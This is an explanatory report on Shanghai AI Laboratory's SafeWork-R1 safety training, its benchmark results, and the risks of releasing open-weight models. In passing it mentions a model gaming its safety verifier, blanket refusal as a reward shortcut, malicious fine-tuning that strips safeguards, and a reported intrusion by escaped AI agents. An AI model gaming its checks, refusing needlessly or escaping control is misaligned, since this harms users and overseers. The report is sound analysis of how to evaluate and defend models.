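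During reinforcement learning, models called verifiers score the answers. The safety verifier can label an answer as unsafe or as an unnecessary refusal. Without the second label, a model could score well by refusing everything. The value verifier judges whether an answer fits human values. For malicious requests, it approves only answers that steer the conversation towards something constructive. The knowledge verifier marks down correct answers that were probably guesses.

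The laboratory combines these judgements with rewards for using the image properly, being helpful and following the required format. It gives them all similar weight so that none dominates. It also trains the model on reworded harmful requests to make it harder to trick.

### The scores before and after

The SafeWork-R1 report gives these results, all in percent:

| Test | What it covers | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
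|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Safety | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Safety | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless requests | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| SIUO | Safety | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Safety average | | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| MMMU | General | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| MathVista | General | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Olympiad | General | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | General | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| GAOKAO-MM | General | 73.1 | 78.2 |
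| General average | | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

SafeWork-R1 became safer without refusing more harmless requests, and it also improved at mathematics and science. This is good evidence that safety and capability didn't have to conflict in this training run. SafeWork-R1's average safety score was also higher than those of GPT-4.1 (84.1) and Claude Opus 4 (75.3), although both are now old models.

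The exception is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. The score fell by 11.4 points, which the report describes as "no significant drop". The general average excludes this test. Including it would cut the average gain from 7.7 points to about 4.5.

It is also hard to tell how much the safety training lowered general scores. SafeLadder teaches general skills as well as safety, so general scores should improve somewhat. Comparing SafeWork-R1 with the original Qwen model can't separate the two effects. A better comparison would be with a copy that had the same general training but no safety training. If that copy scored 75 on the general tests, the safety training would have lowered the general score by about six points, even though both averages rose.

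The laboratory presents the result as "achieving the AI-45° Law", but the scores don't fit a 45-degree line if the law is taken literally. Safety rose by 25.8 points and general ability by 7.7, which gives an angle of about 73 degrees, so SafeWork-R1 would count as having too much safety. That angle is mostly due to the choice of tests, because the Qwen model started with a very low score on SIUO and had a lot of room to improve.

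### How far the safety result can be trusted

All of these figures come from the laboratory's own tests. The least convincing are for jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into answering a harmful request. In attacks spread over several turns, the share of harmless responses rose from 60.6 to 90.2 percent, but the safety verifier that judged the responses had also rewarded the model during training. If the verifier misses some kinds of harmful answer, the model may have learned to give them, and the test would count them as safe. When the researchers read some of the conversations themselves, they found harmful answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

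The standard benchmarks are less circular, but the laboratory chose the risk categories in its training data to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller for kinds of harm outside those categories. The laboratory also had 243 people talk to SafeWork-R1 and four other models, and reported that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading ones. The topics for these conversations also came from two of the benchmarks.

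These tests measure whether SafeWork-R1 gives harmful answers. Unlike the risk analysis reports, they don't test for the dangers for which the Framework sets red lines, such as whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or copy itself to another machine. They also don't place the model in one of the Framework's zones.

The laboratory repeated the training on a smaller Qwen model, a DeepSeek model and its own InternVL3-78B, which works with images and text. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. InternVL3-78B's score on SIUO rose from 44.2 to 86.3 percent, and its general scores rose by 0.1 to 8.6 points. Of the models trained with SafeLadder, it is the closest to the laboratory's main releases, but it is not an InternLM or Intern-S1 model, and its language component also comes from Qwen.

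Some of SafeWork-R1's protection also comes from outside its weights, through extra models that the laboratory can run alongside it to score several possible continuations of an answer and pick the best. On the laboratory's own set of 1,000 safety prompts, this raised SafeWork-R1's score from 77.1 to 93.8. Anyone running SafeWork-R1 on their own computer could leave out the extra models.

The safeguards trained into the weights may not last either. The laboratory put general training before safety training because models tended to lose what they had learned about safety when the order was reversed. A user who downloads a safety-trained model and fine-tunes it on difficult mathematics or chemistry is following that reversed order, and could unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

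## Outside assessments and the problem of open weights

In their companion document on open-weight models, written for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues say that publishing a model's weights undermines the Framework most in the yellow zone. The safeguards for that zone, such as identity checks on customers, work only while the developer runs the interface between the user and the model, and people who download the weights run their own interface. The developer also can't take the weights back if the model later turns out to belong in the red zone.

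Concordia AI co-wrote the Framework and Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so neither is disinterested. Their criticism of the yellow-zone measures is still credible, because it exposes a gap in Concordia AI's own work. Their advice on when to release a model calls for more caution, because Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release.

### What a developer can still do

Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. A capability that is tolerable in a model on the developer's servers may be too dangerous in one that anyone can download, because nobody can watch for abuse and many more people can modify the model. These people range from ordinary users, who rely on published tricks, to well-funded teams with nearly as much expertise and computing power as the developer. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result online. In the earlier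 hospital example, the gang would only have to find a copy with the refusals already removed.

The companion document also adds a fourth factor to E-T-C analysis, societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three factors exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year, once hospitals have repaired their software. Tse and colleagues leave this to a developer's overall judgement and don't say how much lower the thresholds should be.

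Their second recommendation is to test modified versions of the model. The developer fine-tunes the model for harmful tasks or edits its weights, as an attacker would, and then measures what it can do. This comes closer to showing the most an attacker could get out of the model, while ordinary tests give only a lower bound. The difference can be large, because a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge are also fragile, and researchers have broken some of the best ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues therefore put an open-weight model in the green zone only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone had maliciously fine-tuned it.

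A more durable defence is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning can't recover knowledge that a model never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which capabilities.

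Filtering may also impair a science model more than a general one. Much hazardous chemistry is closely related to the ordinary chemistry that Intern-S1 needs, so the finding about unrelated tasks is little reassurance. The laboratory also built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3, so it could filter only the data it added.

The last remedy is staged release, in which a developer gives access to vetted researchers or security partners first and publishes the weights later, if at all. For yellow-zone models, Tse and colleagues recommend this or another form of restricted access. Their example is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3.

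### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to do this by letting it practise in controlled environments. Selected security partners got access first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

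After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use their most capable models for security exploits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available. His company competes with Z.ai, so he also has a stake in the issue.

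The delay helped to the extent that defenders fixed their software in the meantime, which raises resilience in the companion document's sense. But two weeks is a short time for a hospital with old software and few security staff. The delay gave Z.ai no more control over the weights once they were public.

Staged release works best against dangers that shrink with time. Defenders can patch a software flaw during the delay, but a method for making a nerve agent is about as dangerous two weeks later. A similar delay would probably reduce the risk from Intern-S1 less than it did for GLM-5.3, because Intern-S1's most worrying skills would be in chemistry and biology.

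### How close the Intern models are to the frontier

These remedies may be excessive for the laboratory's models. Tse and colleagues wrote their guidance for open-weight models that approach or match the most capable ones. They think releases well below that level need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the open-source community. Applying the full process to every small model would burden a lot of harmless research.

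The evidence on how the Intern models compare with others is mostly indirect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, focusing on developers of the most capable models. The institute, a US non-profit, chose nine companies partly by their position on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026. They include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but not Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is only weak evidence that the laboratory was not a leader in general-purpose models, because the institute also considered investment and region, and kept DeepSeek even though it had no model in the top ten at the time. The laboratory's use of Alibaba models as the starting point for Intern-S1 and the smaller Intern-S2-Preview also suggests that it was not a leader.

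General ability may be the wrong measure, however. Tse and colleagues define the frontier by capabilities "in risk-relevant domains", so their guidance covers a model that excels at hazardous chemistry even if it is mediocre at most other things. The laboratory reported that Intern-S1 beat the leading proprietary models of its time at planning how to synthesise molecules. If that is right, Intern-S1 could be far from the frontier in conversation but close to it in hazardous chemistry, though only tests on hazardous tasks could settle this.

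Even a capable model may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk, and want developers to measure a new model against existing models and tools. For an Intern model built on Qwen, one natural baseline is the Qwen model, which anyone could already download. Publishing the Intern model adds almost no risk if the laboratory's extra scientific training hasn't made it better at hazardous tasks, but if it has, the laboratory can't justify the added risk by saying that Qwen was already available.

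The weakness of this argument is that the baseline keeps rising. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5 percent more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. Each increase looks negligible, but after ten releases the best model is about 63 percent more useful than the original one. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to a similar approach because that approach relies on a moving target and on the developer's internal framework, with no outside oversight.

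Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can test Intern-S1 for dangerous capabilities without the laboratory's permission, and can examine its internal workings, which they usually can't do with a closed model. This matters because the laboratory's own reports on its main models contain little safety testing. Open weights also help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the model-hosting platform Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

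But somebody has to do the checking, and finding a flaw in an open-weight model doesn't fix it. When a company repairs a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the repair. If the laboratory published a safer version of an Intern model, people who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

### The debate at the laboratory's forum

Speakers argued over open release at a forum the laboratory organised on 17 July 2026, during the World AI Conference. Long and Wang (2026) report two speakers' positions in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, an article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

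Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, said he strongly favoured openness in principle. He found it hard to imagine a future in which a powerful AI system was closed and outsiders knew nothing about how it worked. He also accepted that some knowledge is hazardous, and that spreading it widely could be far riskier than people expect.

Sören Mindermann, who leads technical research on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge, thought the important question was how, not whether, to release models openly. He proposed that developers filter the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics out of training data, because it is hard to remove from a model later. He also proposed that cloud providers check who their users are, so that only trusted people can use high-risk capabilities.

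Mindermann's first proposal matches the companion document's advice and would still work after someone downloads the model. How well the second works depends on the model's size. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights of the one-trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro take up about 500 gigabytes. Most people would have to rent computers to run it, and the cloud provider could ask who they were. The weights of the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview would take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics card at home, so no cloud provider would be involved.

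In his keynote at the same forum, Zhou said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5 to 88 percent in a year, while the best models completed only 3 percent of scientific discovery tasks from start to finish, a figure that had barely moved in 18 months. The low rate on discovery tasks makes it less likely that a science model could invent a new weapon on its own. It is less reassuring about known weapons, since making them requires no discovery.

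Another speaker, Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, said that the traditional approach of adding external patches and guardrails had already failed, because a model that can reason and plan can find the gaps in them. Users of open-weight models can simply leave such guardrails out.

### What outsiders say about the laboratory

The clearest outside judgements of the laboratory concern the first version of the Framework and the tests of July 2025. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the test report thorough and thought its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The laboratory had tested models from several companies, including Anthropic, so Clark was well placed to compare the methods, but he was also a competitor.

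AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Framework and the tests as a significant step forward for risk evaluation in China, where researchers had paid limited attention to dangers such as strategic deception. It also says the Chinese work remained far less developed than technical safety research in the United States and Britain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also credits the laboratory with useful tests. Its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists SALAD-Bench, which covers toxic content, persuasion and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and FLAMES, which tests whether a model's answers fit human values.

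This is real praise for the laboratory as an evaluator of other developers' models. It is little evidence of how the laboratory acts as a developer, because a good test can't protect anyone from a model that hasn't been tested with it. Few outside observers seem to have compared the laboratory's principles with its own releases.

### The lists that leave the laboratory out

Two well-known reviews of developers' safety policies omit the laboratory for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analyses twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It places them in the context of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish a policy for managing severe risks. Sixteen companies made the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more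 joined later.

METR doesn't explain why the laboratory is missing from its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the index covers only companies that signed, and the laboratory didn't. It lists twelve companies with published policies, six that had not yet published one, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something related. These twenty are all the companies that signed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) also left out the laboratory. It graded only companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish, so the omission was not a verdict on the laboratory's Framework. It scored the same twelve policies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent, so inclusion was hardly a sign of excellence.

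Adding the Framework to these lists fairly would also be difficult. The twelve policies describe what a company will do with its own models, and Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for wording such as "may consider". The Framework is guidance for developers in general, so it could describe every stage of risk management well and still leave open whether the laboratory will follow those stages before it publishes the next Intern model. A short policy committing the laboratory to follow them would be easier to grade, and outsiders could more easily hold the laboratory to it.

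### Judgements of Chinese AI safety in general

Much of what outsiders write about AI safety in China concerns companies or the government and doesn't apply directly to the laboratory. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek an F. It criticised all three for having no published safety framework and for deferring entirely to government guidance on the most serious risks. The laboratory has at least published a framework, while Z.ai had not published one of its own by June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute also gave failing grades to xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe, so it didn't regard weak safety as a specifically Chinese problem.

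The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety, the kind of gap the AI-45° Law warns against. GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's model, however, and an Intern model could do better or worse.

Other assessments cover official policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes innovation as the immediate priority of China's leaders. Sheehan and Singer's later *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) examines the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is separate from the laboratory's similarly named framework. It finds growing worry about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

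This worry hasn't yet stopped open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing officials were willing to tolerate the risks of publishing the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. That may change. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may set different rules for different tiers of model. Somebody would then have to assign each Intern model to a tier, much as the Framework already asks developers to place theirs in zones.
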